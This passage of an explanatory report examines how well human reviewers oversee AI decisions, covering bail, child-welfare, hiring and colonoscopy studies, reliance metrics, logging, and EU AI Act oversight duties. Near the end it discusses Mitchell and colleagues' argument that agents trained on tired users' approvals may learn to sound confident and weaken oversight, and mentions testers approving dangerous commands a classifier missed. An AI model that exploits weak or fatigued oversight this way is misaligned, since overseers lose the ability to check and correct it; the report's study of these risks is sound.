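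### Why the two bail studies seem to disagree

In Dane County the judge did at least as well as the algorithm, while in the other city most judges did worse. The studies differed in their places, judges and tools, and also in how they compared judges with algorithms. Ben-Michael and colleagues scored the PSA's recommendations without adjustment, and the PSA recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases while the judge set it in about 25%. Many of the tool's extra mistakes may have come from a cutoff that was too strict. Angelova and colleagues removed this effect by moving the algorithm's cutoff to match each judge's release rate.

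In signal detection terms, Ben-Michael and colleagues measured the effects of sensitivity and response bias together, while Angelova and colleagues isolated something close to sensitivity. An organisation deciding whether to remove its reviewers needs the combined comparison if it can't change the AI's cutoff. If it can, the sensitivity comparison is more useful, because changing the cutoff of a strict algorithm that ranks people well may improve decisions more than having a human review them.

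Neither study fully covers all three arms. The Dane County study has results for a human alone and a human with advice, but only a range of possible results for the algorithm alone. The study in the other city had no judges working without the algorithm, so it can't show whether the advice improved the judges' decisions.

Judges may also follow or ignore advice for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before a vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to normal soon afterwards. Misconduct rates hardly changed, so public accountability did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that a recommendation of leniency increased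 lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases. Albright thinks recommendations may change the consequences judges face for their decisions. For instance, a judge who releases someone on an algorithm's advice may expect less blame if the release goes badly.

### A fault in Allegheny County

A software fault in a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, created an experiment that researchers could not ethically have run. In August 2016, the county gave its child-welfare hotline staff a tool that scores each call from 1 to 20. The score estimates the risk that a child will end up in care or that someone will call about the child again. Staff use it, along with the call and the county's records, to decide whether to send an investigator. When the score for the risk of a child going into care is 18 or higher, the tool labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need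 a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

Some time after the launch, the tool was found to have been displaying some wrong scores because database queries had returned zeros where a family's records contained other values. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen. Most of the displayed scores were right or nearly right, but some were far off.

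Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong. They sent an investigator in nearly 60% of cases where the tool displayed a score between 11 and 15 that should have been higher, compared with about 30% of other cases with a displayed score in that range. They also investigated 66% of all cases labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those given the label by mistake.

The tool seems to have changed which families staff investigated. Among cases that a correct score would have labelled mandatory, the share they investigated rose from 58% before the launch to 71% afterwards, while the overall share stayed at about 45%.

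This kind of fault is informative because the mistakes were real rather than planted, and staff were doing their normal jobs without knowing that anyone would study how they handled wrong scores. Researchers could also recover the score that the tool should have displayed and compare each decision with it. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that deliberately giving staff false scores about real children would have been unethical.

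However, the corrected score is only what the tool would have estimated with the right data, and it could still be wrong about the child. The investigators' findings are a better check. Among investigated families with displayed scores of 11 to 15, the county opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, but for only 15% of the others. This supports the staff's judgement, but it covers only the families they chose to investigate, so the selective-labels problem applies here too.

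The staff also did less well with scores that were too high, investigating these cases about as often as others with the same displayed score, except at the top of the scale. They could have made these decisions without noticing that any score was wrong, since someone who listened carefully to the call and read the records would investigate more of the high-risk families, whatever the screen displayed. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff might have detected the fault if the tool had displayed the data behind each score, though they might also have trusted that data and stopped checking the records.

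The hotline results are much more encouraging than those of the heart-sound study, in which physicians abandoned correct answers as the AI failed. The hotline staff could hear the call and read the original records, and they had learned to do the job before the tool existed. We don't know whether people who had always worked with the tool would have done as well.

### Discriminatory advice in hiring and lending

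An employer that adds a human reviewer to make decisions fairer should measure whether the decisions become fairer. The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the European Commission's science service, tested this with about 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany who made hiring or lending decisions. Some got recommendations from an AI that discriminated, and others from an AI programmed to be fair. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025) reports that participants were equally likely to follow either one. Their review did not prevent discrimination when the AI was biased.

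Participants' decisions were less biased by gender when the AI was fair than when it was discriminatory, but their own prejudices still affected their decisions. Having people review a fair AI's decisions could therefore make them less fair. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. Sterz and colleagues would class this as a problem of intentions, which training people to spot biased advice would not fix.

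According to a conference abstract by Gaudeul and colleagues, participants followed the AI's advice in 55% of cases. The JRC's EU Policy Lab (2024) had earlier written that they "largely ignored" the advice. These descriptions could both be true, because people can agree with advice that had no influence on them. Measuring its influence requires knowing what they would have chosen without it.

Another hiring experiment, by a team that included University of Washington researchers, did have such a baseline. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, participants picked three of five candidates to interview in each of four rounds. Four of the candidates were equally qualified, and details such as names signalled their race. Participants had no AI advice in the first round, then saw neutral, moderately biased and severely biased advice in the later rounds. Their choices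 came to reflect the bias in the advice. The candidates were fictional, and the researchers simulated the AI to control its bias, so the effect may be larger or smaller in real recruitment.

In the bail study, Angelova and colleagues measured fairness by comparing release rates for white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to commit misconduct. Only about a third of the judges had a smaller racial gap than the algorithm. Judges who were more accurate than the algorithm also tended to be fairer, so that court showed no general trade-off between accuracy and fairness.

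### Harsh marks from a machine

*Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) describes an experiment in which teachers reviewed a deliberately wrong mark, randomly labelled as coming from "a human" or "an AI". Because the labels were random, any difference between the two groups had to come from what the teachers believed about the source.

Silicon Canals, a technology news site, reports that 1,339 teachers in Greece took part. The suggested mark was always five, which was too harsh for a student who had answered four of five questions correctly and deserved an eight, and too generous for a student who had answered one correctly and deserved a two. Each teacher then gave their own mark, and the researchers measured how far it was from the fair mark, a distance they call the "grading fairness gap". A teacher who raised a five to a seven when the fair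 mark was eight would have a gap of one. Despite its name, the gap measures the error in a mark and does not compare groups of students.

When the suggestion was too harsh, the average gap was 22% larger if teachers thought it came from an AI. Goulas and colleagues attribute more than half of this effect to teachers seeing the algorithm as more capable and responsible. Whether teachers thought the suggestion came from an AI made no detectable difference when it was too generous. Yet many teachers say they don't trust AI in general, according to *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026).

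The experiment shows that the same reviewer may correct the same mistake less fully when it comes from a machine. A school that had measured how well teachers correct each other's marking could therefore overestimate how well they would correct an AI's. The experiment doesn't show that review made the marks worse. Every suggested mark was wrong, so almost any correction in the right direction would have helped, and teachers had no correct marks to spoil.

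### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong cases

If reviewed decisions are no better than the AI's, the reviewers may be following the AI too often or too rarely. They may also follow it about as often as they should, but in the wrong cases. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) separates these problems by comparing a reviewer with two ideal ones:

- The first ideal reviewer makes the best possible use of the available information to decide when to follow the AI. Call this reviewer's score *R*.
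- The second has to follow the AI exactly as often as the real reviewer does, but picks the best cases in which to follow it. Call this score *Rᵐ*.

If the real reviewer's score is *B*, then:

reliance loss = (*R* − *Rᵐ*) / Δ

discrimination loss = (*Rᵐ* − *B*) / Δ

Reliance loss is the performance lost by following the AI too often or too rarely. Discrimination loss is the performance lost by failing to tell the AI's good advice from its bad. Δ is the most an ideal reviewer could gain over using the human or the AI alone, whichever performs better.

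Consider 100 yes-or-no cases in which a reviewer's first judgement differs from the AI's. The AI is right in 70 and the reviewer in 30. Assume that an ideal reviewer could work out from the file who is right each time, so *R* is 100. Always following the AI would score 70, so Δ is 30. Now take two real reviewers:

| | Reviewer C | Reviewer D |
|---|---|---|
| Cases in which they follow the AI | 45 | 70 |
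| Best possible score at that level, *Rᵐ* | 75 | 100 |
| Actual score, *B* | 71 | 58 |
| Reliance loss | 25/30 = 83% | 0/30 = 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 4/30 = 13% | 42/30 = 140% |

C is good at telling when the AI is right but doesn't follow it often enough. Of the 45 times C follows the AI, the AI is right 43 times. Showing C evidence of how accurate the AI is would probably help. D follows the AI exactly as often as an ideal reviewer would, but chooses at random when to follow it. A manager who looked only at D's approval rate would see no problem. D needs better information about the cases, or about where the AI tends to fail.

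When the two losses add up to more than 100%, the reviewer does worse than the better of the two alone, which in this example is the AI. D's losses total 140%, and D makes 58 correct decisions to the AI's 70. C's losses total 97%, so C beats the AI by one case.

To calculate these losses, an organisation needs the right answer in each case and the judgement the reviewer made before seeing the AI's. It also has to estimate how well an ideal reviewer could have done with the same information. If the file doesn't contain enough to tell when the AI is wrong, *R* will be well below 100, and the gap between *R* and 100 isn't the reviewer's fault.

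## Why is human review hard to record and score?

To calculate these losses, an organisation must know what its reviewers thought before they saw the AI's answer and what the right answer was, but most review logs contain neither. Even a carefully calculated score depends on who else checks the case, whether the reviewers know that someone is measuring them, and how long they have worked with the AI.

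### Attention leaves little trace

A log records a reviewer's clicks, but not what the reviewer read or understood. Eye tracking at least records where someone looked. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) describes a study in which doctors' eyes travelled a significantly shorter distance over videos of colonoscopies (camera examinations of the bowel) when an AI marked possible growths. A hospital that saw this in its own staff might suspect that they had begun to wait for the AI's marks instead of searching.

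But people can look at something without noticing it. Drew, Võ and Wolfe (2013), in *The Invisible Gorilla Strikes Again*, asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and put a picture of a gorilla into one set of scans. Twenty did not notice the gorilla, and eye tracking showed that most of those 20 had looked straight at it.

Employers can also require reviewers to give reasons for their decisions. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) suggest asking reviewers questions at high-stakes moments, such as "what assumption does this approval rest on?" A reviewer who hasn't read the file will find that hard to answer well. But a reviewer who gets the same question fifty times a day will probably start pasting in stock text or letting an AI answer, so it's better to ask rarely and have someone read the answers.

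A comprehension question is easier to score. It asks for a fact that appears only in the file, such as how long an applicant was out of work. Suppose each question has four answer choices, reviewers who read the file always answer correctly, and the others guess. A reviewer who reads a share *r* of the files can then expect to score *r* + (1 − *r*)/4, so someone who scores 70% has read about 60% of them. But a reviewer who read a file may still have judged the facts in it badly.

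The most useful record for scoring is the reviewer's own judgement, written down before the AI's answer appears. In the heart-sound study, this step let the researchers see that physicians were giving up right answers, though it did not improve the physicians' final decisions. But the reviewer has to do the whole job first, which uses up most of the time the AI was supposed to save. An organisation can limit this extra work by requiring the step in only one in twenty cases, chosen at random. A reviewer can't first write their own version of 2,000 lines of code produced by an AI agent, but they could list in advance the tests that the code ought to pass.

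Even a complete record of which answers reviewers checked can give a misleading picture of how well they reviewed. Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI's marking of 82 test answers, which is less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often checked every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. Some concentrated on borderline cases, or on answers where they expected the AI to be too generous. Others chose answers that were easy and enjoyable to mark. These two ways of selecting answers would look much the same in a log, and both would look less diligent than checking everything, although concentrating on borderline cases may be the best use of 20 minutes.

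Mitchell and colleagues propose tracking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes rise. This might distinguish strategic reviewers from idle ones, but the measure is new and not yet established.

### When the right answer is late or expensive

Some errors take years to discover. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had their mammograms read either with AI support or in the standard way. Readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it. To learn how many cancers the readers had missed, the researchers had to wait and count those found between that screening and the next. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without, a difference that could be due to chance. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

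A hospital can't wait that long to find out how its staff are doing, so it uses an early indicator. For colonoscopy, this is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer). It differs from the detection rates discussed so far because nobody knows how many patients had an adenoma that the doctor missed. It is still useful because patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

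Even this indicator requires a laboratory to examine each growth. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) instead counted examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm. That made a study of 5,013 colonoscopies practical, but the doctors estimated polyp sizes themselves, and the researchers suspect that inexperienced doctors overestimated.

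A benefits office may learn the right answer months later through an appeal, but only for people who appeal. The best remedy is to pick a random sample of decisions, including ones nobody complained about, and have a specialist investigate each one fully. This is expensive, but the office would learn more about its reviewers from a few hundred such cases than from thousands of self-selected appeals.

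### When experts disagree about the answer

Waiting to see how a decision turns out does not help to score a review if people disagree about what counts as an error. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 40 of the men and 20 of the women meet the requirements. An AI shortlists exactly those 60 people, so it shortlists men at twice the rate of women. A reviewer who flags the list as discriminatory has caught an error if fairness requires equal shortlisting rates, but has raised a false alarm if it requires only that equally qualified applicants be treated alike. The requirements may also be unfair. An employer has to choose a standard before it scores its reviewers, or report the score under both.

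Research quality is just as contentious. In 2014 the machine-learning conference now called NeurIPS sent 166 papers to two separate committees. The committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of them, and one committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. One expert's opinion is therefore a poor standard for scoring a reviewer of AI-written research.

Double review and expert panels are the usual remedy:

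1. Two people judge each case separately, without seeing each other's answers or, ideally, the AI's.
2. If they agree, their answer becomes the ground truth.
3. If they disagree, a third expert or a panel decides and writes down why.
4. Cases that the panel can't settle get the label "disputed". The organisation reports them separately, because dropping them would make the reviewers look better than they are.

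Raw agreement can sound more impressive than it is. The two committees agreed on 74% of papers, but each accepted only about a quarter. Committees that accepted a quarter at random would agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of papers. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.74 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625) ≈ 0.31

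A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The committees were much closer to chance than 74% suggests.

High agreement shows that reviewers apply a standard consistently, but they may be consistently wrong. Two benefits officers trained on the same faulty guideline will wrongly refuse the same claims. Low agreement is more conclusive, because when two people disagree on a yes-or-no question with a right answer, one of them must be wrong.

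Double review can also help estimate how many errors both reviewers missed, using a method ecologists use to count fish. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real errors in a batch, another finds 30, and 24 of these are the same. The first reviewer caught 24 of the second's 30, or 80%. If that rate holds for the whole batch, the first reviewer's 40 errors are 80% of a total of about 50. Together the reviewers found 46, so they both missed about four. The organisation has to confirm only the errors that someone flagged, which takes much less work than checking every case. But the method assumes that the two reviewers' misses are unrelated. Some errors are hard for everyone to spot, so the true number of misses is probably higher.

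### Staff who know they are being measured

People often work differently when someone is watching. Hospital staff, for example, clean their hands more often when an observer is on the ward. A one-week test of reviewers may therefore measure how well they can work rather than how well they usually do. Continuous, low-level testing is better, because few people can keep up the extra effort for a year.

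Recording human review also means collecting data on employees all year. Mitchell and colleagues, who recommend monitoring reviewers, acknowledge that it is a form of workplace surveillance and that employers could reuse the data to judge performance. EU data protection law requires employers to tell staff what they collect and why, and to collect only what they need for that purpose. Consent is rarely a sound legal basis, because employees can't easily refuse. In Germany, if employees have elected a works council to represent them, the employer also needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor behaviour or performance.

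These rules still allow unannounced tests. An employer can announce the programme without revealing which cases are tests, as Evans and colleagues did with their radiologists. It can agree with staff representatives on who sees the results and when it will delete them. It can also report results by team to protect individuals, and a small number of planted errors usually can't support individual scores. However, a team average can hide one person who needs help. If the employer does need individual scores, Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to a missed error with a break, a rotation or retraining, which gives reviewers less reason to game the test.

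### The moral crumple zone

Individual scores can also make it easier to blame the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who had little control over an automated system but takes the blame when it fails. The term refers to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Blaming the person protects the system and its makers.

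The fatal Uber crash in Tempe partly fits this description. Prosecutors declined to charge the company, and the safety driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. She had been watching a show on her phone, so she was partly at fault. But the US National Transportation Safety Board also faulted Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and removing the second person from its test cars. A score that recorded only the driver's lapse would have left out Uber's failures.

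Fear of blame also affects the reviews themselves. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, the computer scientist Allan Tucker points out that a doctor who wrongly overrules an AI has to defend that decision, so agreeing may seem safer. A hospital that investigated every mistaken override but no mistaken approvals would encourage its doctors to agree with the AI.

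Gaube and colleagues warn against arrangements that give people responsibility for preventing harm without the agency to prevent it. Recording the conditions of each review can help employers score people fairly. Suppose a reviewer catches 30 of 50 errors, or 60%. In 15 of the 50 cases, the file was incomplete or the queue left too little time, and the reviewer caught only two of those errors. In the other 35, the reviewer caught 28, or 80%. The employer should track both rates, because the 80% is a fairer score for the reviewer and the 60% measures the protection the public gets.

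### Who caught the error?

A case often passes through several checks. Imagine that a benefits office's AI drafts 100 wrong decisions. A second AI screens the drafts, a reviewer checks what is left, a supervisor checks again, and people can appeal:

| Stage | Wrong decisions that reach it | Caught | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI pre-screen | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| Reviewer | 50 | 20 | 40% |
| Supervisor | 30 | 6 | 20% |
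| Appeals desk | 24 | 4 | 17% |

Together the four stages catch 80 of the 100 errors, although the reviewer catches only 40% of the errors that reach review. The same reviewer might have caught 70% before the office introduced the pre-screen, which removes the easy errors. Anyone who compared the two scores would wrongly conclude that the reviewer had got worse.

The number of catches doesn't show what a stage contributes either. If the office removed the reviewer and the later stages kept their catch rates, the supervisor would catch ten of the remaining 50 errors and the appeals desk about seven. About 33 errors would escape instead of 20, so the reviewer's 20 catches prevent about 13 escapes. The overlap between stages can be much larger. Anthropic's testers, for example, caught very few dangerous commands that its classifier missed.

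Correcting an error on appeal is worse than catching it early, because the person affected may have gone months without money. The office should therefore record how long each error was in effect and at which stage it ended. This requires one case number that follows a decision through every stage, and a record of what the people handling it at each stage saw. The office could then plant errors at the start of the process to see which stage stops them, as long as it removes any that reach the end before they affect anyone.

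Some oversight prevents errors from appearing. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the oversight of AI agents into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. Someone who steers an agent away from a bad plan in the first minute leaves no error for a reviewer to catch, and so gets no credit in a table like the one above. Logging changes to the plan would record part of that contribution, but nobody can be sure what the agent would have done otherwise.

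Splitting oversight between people can also weaken it. In a worked example of AI in hiring, Gaube and colleagues found that two designated overseers might each leave the problem to the other. A log that names one person for each decision reduces this risk.

### Does unaided skill fade?

A reviewer's score can also go out of date if working with AI erodes the skill needed to check it. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish clinics that introduced an AI for spotting growths in late 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the AI was on during an examination. The researchers compared examinations without AI in the three months or so before it arrived with those in the three months after:

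| | Examinations | At least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Doctors found adenomas no more often with the AI than they had before it was introduced. The last two rows alone would suggest that the AI helps, because doctors found adenomas more often with it on than with it off. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that some randomised trials have exaggerated the benefit of AI in the same way, by comparing it with doctors whose unaided performance had already declined because of AI use. Zhou replies that one would have to check whether the doctors in each trial had used AI before. The same problem could affect any comparison of a human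 alone with a human using AI, because people's unaided performance may have changed since they began using it.

The study can't establish that the AI caused the fall. Patients were not randomly assigned to the periods before and after, and the clinics' workload changed between them. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, told the Science Media Centre that the workload could explain the lower rate, and that three months is very short for experts to lose a skill. Zhou adds that the study did not report how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which strongly affects what they find.

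The other evidence is mixed. More of the later patients were men, who have more adenomas, which should have raised the rate. But the rate fell most at the two clinics where it had been highest, as one would expect if their earlier results had been partly luck. The number of advanced adenomas per examination hardly changed. In a published reply to critics, Budzyń and two co-authors called the work "hypothesis-generating".

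The trial by Pedersen and colleagues found no lasting loss of skill. Thirteen Norwegian doctors did colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before they had AI and in 27.2% after it was taken away. For the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 36.3%, but it barely changed after adjustment for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. The trial does not rule out a moderate loss, since the confidence interval for the experienced doctors is compatible with a fall to about 23%. The doctors also gained experience over the years of the study, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

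Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors alternated between days with and without AI, so they may have got into the habit of waiting for its marks. The Norwegian doctors had to work without it for an extended period, so any such habit could have worn off. Other research is mostly reassuring. Pedersen and colleagues report that detection without AI did not decline in a three-year study, which was the subject of an editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*. In a study of only six doctors, *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that those who had trained with AI did better in later examinations. *Augmentation or erosion?* classes the evidence for lost skill as a "signal", which is weaker than a demonstrated effect.

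It is sensible for employers to keep testing. In a letter about the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend auditing doctors' performance separately with and without AI, and scheduling regular practice with the AI off. They argue that doctors may be moving their effort to other parts of the job, which is harmless as long as they can still recognise when the AI's output is misleading.

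### Do AI agents wear down the people who oversee them?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi go further. They argue that current AI agents, which carry out many steps on their own, erode the very abilities that people need to oversee them, or as they put it, "oversight degrades the overseer." Their argument builds on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets for the moments when it fails. It has three main steps:

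1. Agents ask too much of their users, who must pursue their own goal while following a fast stream of plans, tool calls and results, and approving actions along the way.
2. People respond by taking shortcuts, and over time they lose attention, critical thinking and knowledge of the task.
3. Developers may train new agents on users' approvals. If tired users approve whatever sounds confident, the agents learn to sound confident, and oversight gets weaker still.

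The evidence for the first step is good. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, which Passi co-wrote, found experienced developers treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. Anthropic's experiment, in which testers approved most of the dangerous commands, also supports it. Both show people overseeing agents badly, but neither shows that their oversight got worse.

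The evidence for the second step is much weaker. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study, which has the weaknesses described above and concerns a tool that marks images rather than an agent. They also cite a study that found weaker connectivity between brain regions in people who wrote essays with a language model, but those people may only have been working less hard at the time. Much of the remaining evidence consists of users' own accounts of boredom and lost focus, and of experiments in which people relied too much on AI in a single sitting. Fatigue at the end of a shift is a real problem, but it may go away after a night's sleep.

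Mitchell and colleagues present the third step as a potential risk. They support one part of it with research in which users preferred and trusted AI models that agreed with them more. They do not show that any developer's agents have become harder to oversee because of approvals given by tired reviewers.

They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions as it works, and that agents are improving faster than research on their users. This is a good reason to doubt that adaptation will happen by itself, but it isn't evidence of lasting decline.

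Many of the remedies Mitchell and colleagues propose make sense even if overseeing AI agents causes no lasting loss of skill. Breaks, fewer approval requests and regular practice without AI would also help people who are merely tired or bored. To test whether the loss is lasting, a company could randomly assign some of its programmers to oversee agents for six months while others wrote their own code. It would ask both groups to find the same planted errors at the start, at the end, and again after a month without agents. If the overseers caught fewer errors at the end but recovered within the month, the problem would be habit or fatigue. If they didn't recover, Mitchell and colleagues would have much stronger evidence for their claim.

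## What do laws and standards require organisations to measure?

The European Union's AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to state how accurate their systems are, but it does not require anyone to state how many errors human overseers catch. High-risk systems include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education, medicine and public services. The Act gives separate duties to the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, which uses it. For a program that screens CVs, the provider is usually a software company and the deployer is the employer.

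### Two neighbouring articles

Article 15 of the EU AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires a high-risk system to be appropriately accurate throughout its life. The provider must state the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, and the European Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods. The article sets no minimum accuracy, and a provider could choose a metric that makes its system look good. For example, a program that screens for a disease affecting 2% of people would be 98% accurate if it cleared everyone. But a buyer can see the figure and ask how the provider calculated it.

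Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The article does not set a measure of effective oversight or require anyone to declare one.

The only quantity Article 14 specifies is the number of people who must confirm a match made by remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist. At least two competent people must separately confirm the match before the deployer acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police, border, migration and asylum work.

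The value of the second reviewer depends on how independently the two work. Suppose each would wrongly confirm 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer sees the first one's answer and always agrees, the pair will still confirm 10%. An inspector could not tell these cases apart by counting signatures, since both produce two.

### Which parts of Article 14 can organisations test?

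Article 14(4) lists five things that a system must enable its overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". An organisation could test each of them, at least in part:

| What overseers must be able to do | A possible test | What it would measure |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for problems | Ask which cases the system is likely to get wrong, then simulate a malfunction | Share of failures predicted, and time until someone reports the malfunction |
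| (b) Remain aware of automation bias | Compare their accuracy without AI advice and with wrong advice | Accuracy lost to wrong advice |
| (c) Interpret the output correctly | Ask what particular scores and warnings mean | Share of correct answers |
| (d) Disregard, override or reverse the output | Plant errors, and check that overrides take effect | Detection rate, and share of overrides that stand |
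| (e) Stop the system safely | Hold an unannounced drill | Time until the system reaches a safe state |

Stopping the system is the easiest to test, because the test needs only a stopwatch and a safe time to run it. Interpretation is also fairly easy to test. If a lending tool scores an applicant 80 out of 100, the loan officer should know whether this means an 80% chance of repayment or a better score than 80% of applicants.

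Item (b) is the weakest, because it requires only awareness. The experts in the EduPanel study knew that the AI could be wrong, yet they caught only 44% of the planted errors. Measuring the bias itself requires comparing reviewers' accuracy with and without wrong advice from the AI. If reviewers get 85% of cases right on their own, but only 60% of equally difficult cases when the AI suggests a wrong answer, the wrong advice has lowered their accuracy by 25 percentage points.

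All five items describe what the system must make possible. A system can fully comply with Article 14 even if the deployer's staff approve everything without reading it. The deployer's own duties cover how staff use the system.

### What deployers have to do

Article 26 of the EU AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep the automatic logs under their control for at least six months. In Donabedian's terms, the rules on staff concern structure. The logs might allow a deployer to calculate an override rate, but Article 26 does not require deployers to calculate either an override rate or a detection rate.

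Adding a human reviewer does not exempt a deployer from these duties. Data Protection Report's legal commentary *Is my use case a high-risk AI system?* (2026) reports that, under the European Commission's non-binding *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI* (2026), a high-risk system stays high-risk even if a person reviews its output. The Commission plans further guidelines on the duties of providers and deployers of high-risk systems, and could use them to explain how to measure oversight.

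The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) weakened the Act's separate duty on AI literacy, which concerns training staff to use AI. Article 4 originally required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy. Now they must "take measures to support" its development, but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. Lawmakers wanted to reduce the burden, particularly on smaller companies. An employer can now probably comply by running a suitable course, without measuring whether anyone learned from it.

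### When the duties apply

The same regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also postponed the rules for high-risk systems. Many of these, including Articles 14, 15 and 26, were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The new dates depend on the system:

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Used for a purpose listed in the Act, such as hiring or credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
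| Part of a regulated product, such as a medical device | From 2 August 2028 |
| On the market before the relevant date | Only if its design changes significantly after that date |
| Intended for use by public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest, even if the design has not changed |

The exemption for older systems could last indefinitely. If a provider sells one copy of a hiring tool before December 2027, it can keep selling the same model afterwards without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. AI products change often, so many will probably lose the exemption, but providers and regulators may disagree about which changes are significant.

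For AI in regulated products, the Commission can also limit particular requirements, including those in Article 14, where the product's own safety law gives equivalent protection. It has until 2 August 2027 to specify these cases.

EU lawmakers said the rules were delayed mainly because standards, guidance and national enforcement authorities were not ready on time.

### The unfinished standards

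A harmonised standard turns a legal requirement into technical specifications, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. Once the EU cites a standard in its Official Journal, authorities presume that any product meeting the standard also meets the part of the law it covers. The standard on human oversight could therefore largely determine what "effectively" means in practice.

The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC are still writing the standard. The German standards institute, DIN, published the draft, prEN 18229-3, on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October, according to its *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026). The standard on quality management is further along, with an approval date of June 2026, according to CEN's *Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*.

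The oversight draft has a clause called "Testing for automation bias", so its drafters evidently see the bias as something to test for as well as warn people about. According to DIN's table of contents, the clause is less than a page long, which leaves little room for a detailed test procedure. Other clauses cover reaction times, overload and ways to override the system, but no heading mentions a detection rate.

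The draft is also mainly for organisations that put AI systems on the market or into service, according to BSI's *AI trustworthiness framework*. An employer that buys a finished product may therefore get little direct instruction on testing its own staff.

A companion standard covers logs. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* gives 30 May 2027 as the planned publication date. The draft has a clause on recording who takes part in a review, but it is in the part on remote biometric identification. If other systems don't log who reviewed what, their deployers will have to keep that record themselves.

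CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a temporary procedure to speed up AI standards. If the response to a draft is positive, the two bodies skip the final vote and deal with the comments in the next version. If they do this with the oversight draft, requests for stricter testing may have to wait for a second edition.

ISO/IEC 42105, a separate international standard on human oversight, was a committee draft when Langer and colleagues wrote about compliance testing in 2025. Committee drafts normally go through at least one more round of drafting and voting.

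### Checklists and empirical tests

While the standards are unfinished, auditors have to choose their own way to check compliance. Langer and colleagues describe a range of options with checklists at one end and empirical tests at the other. Their sample checklist has three items, each taken almost directly from Article 14:

- Someone has made the overseer aware of their tendency to trust AI outputs too much.
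- The overseer has had adequate training to understand what the system can and cannot do.
- The system has a stop button that lets the overseer intervene.

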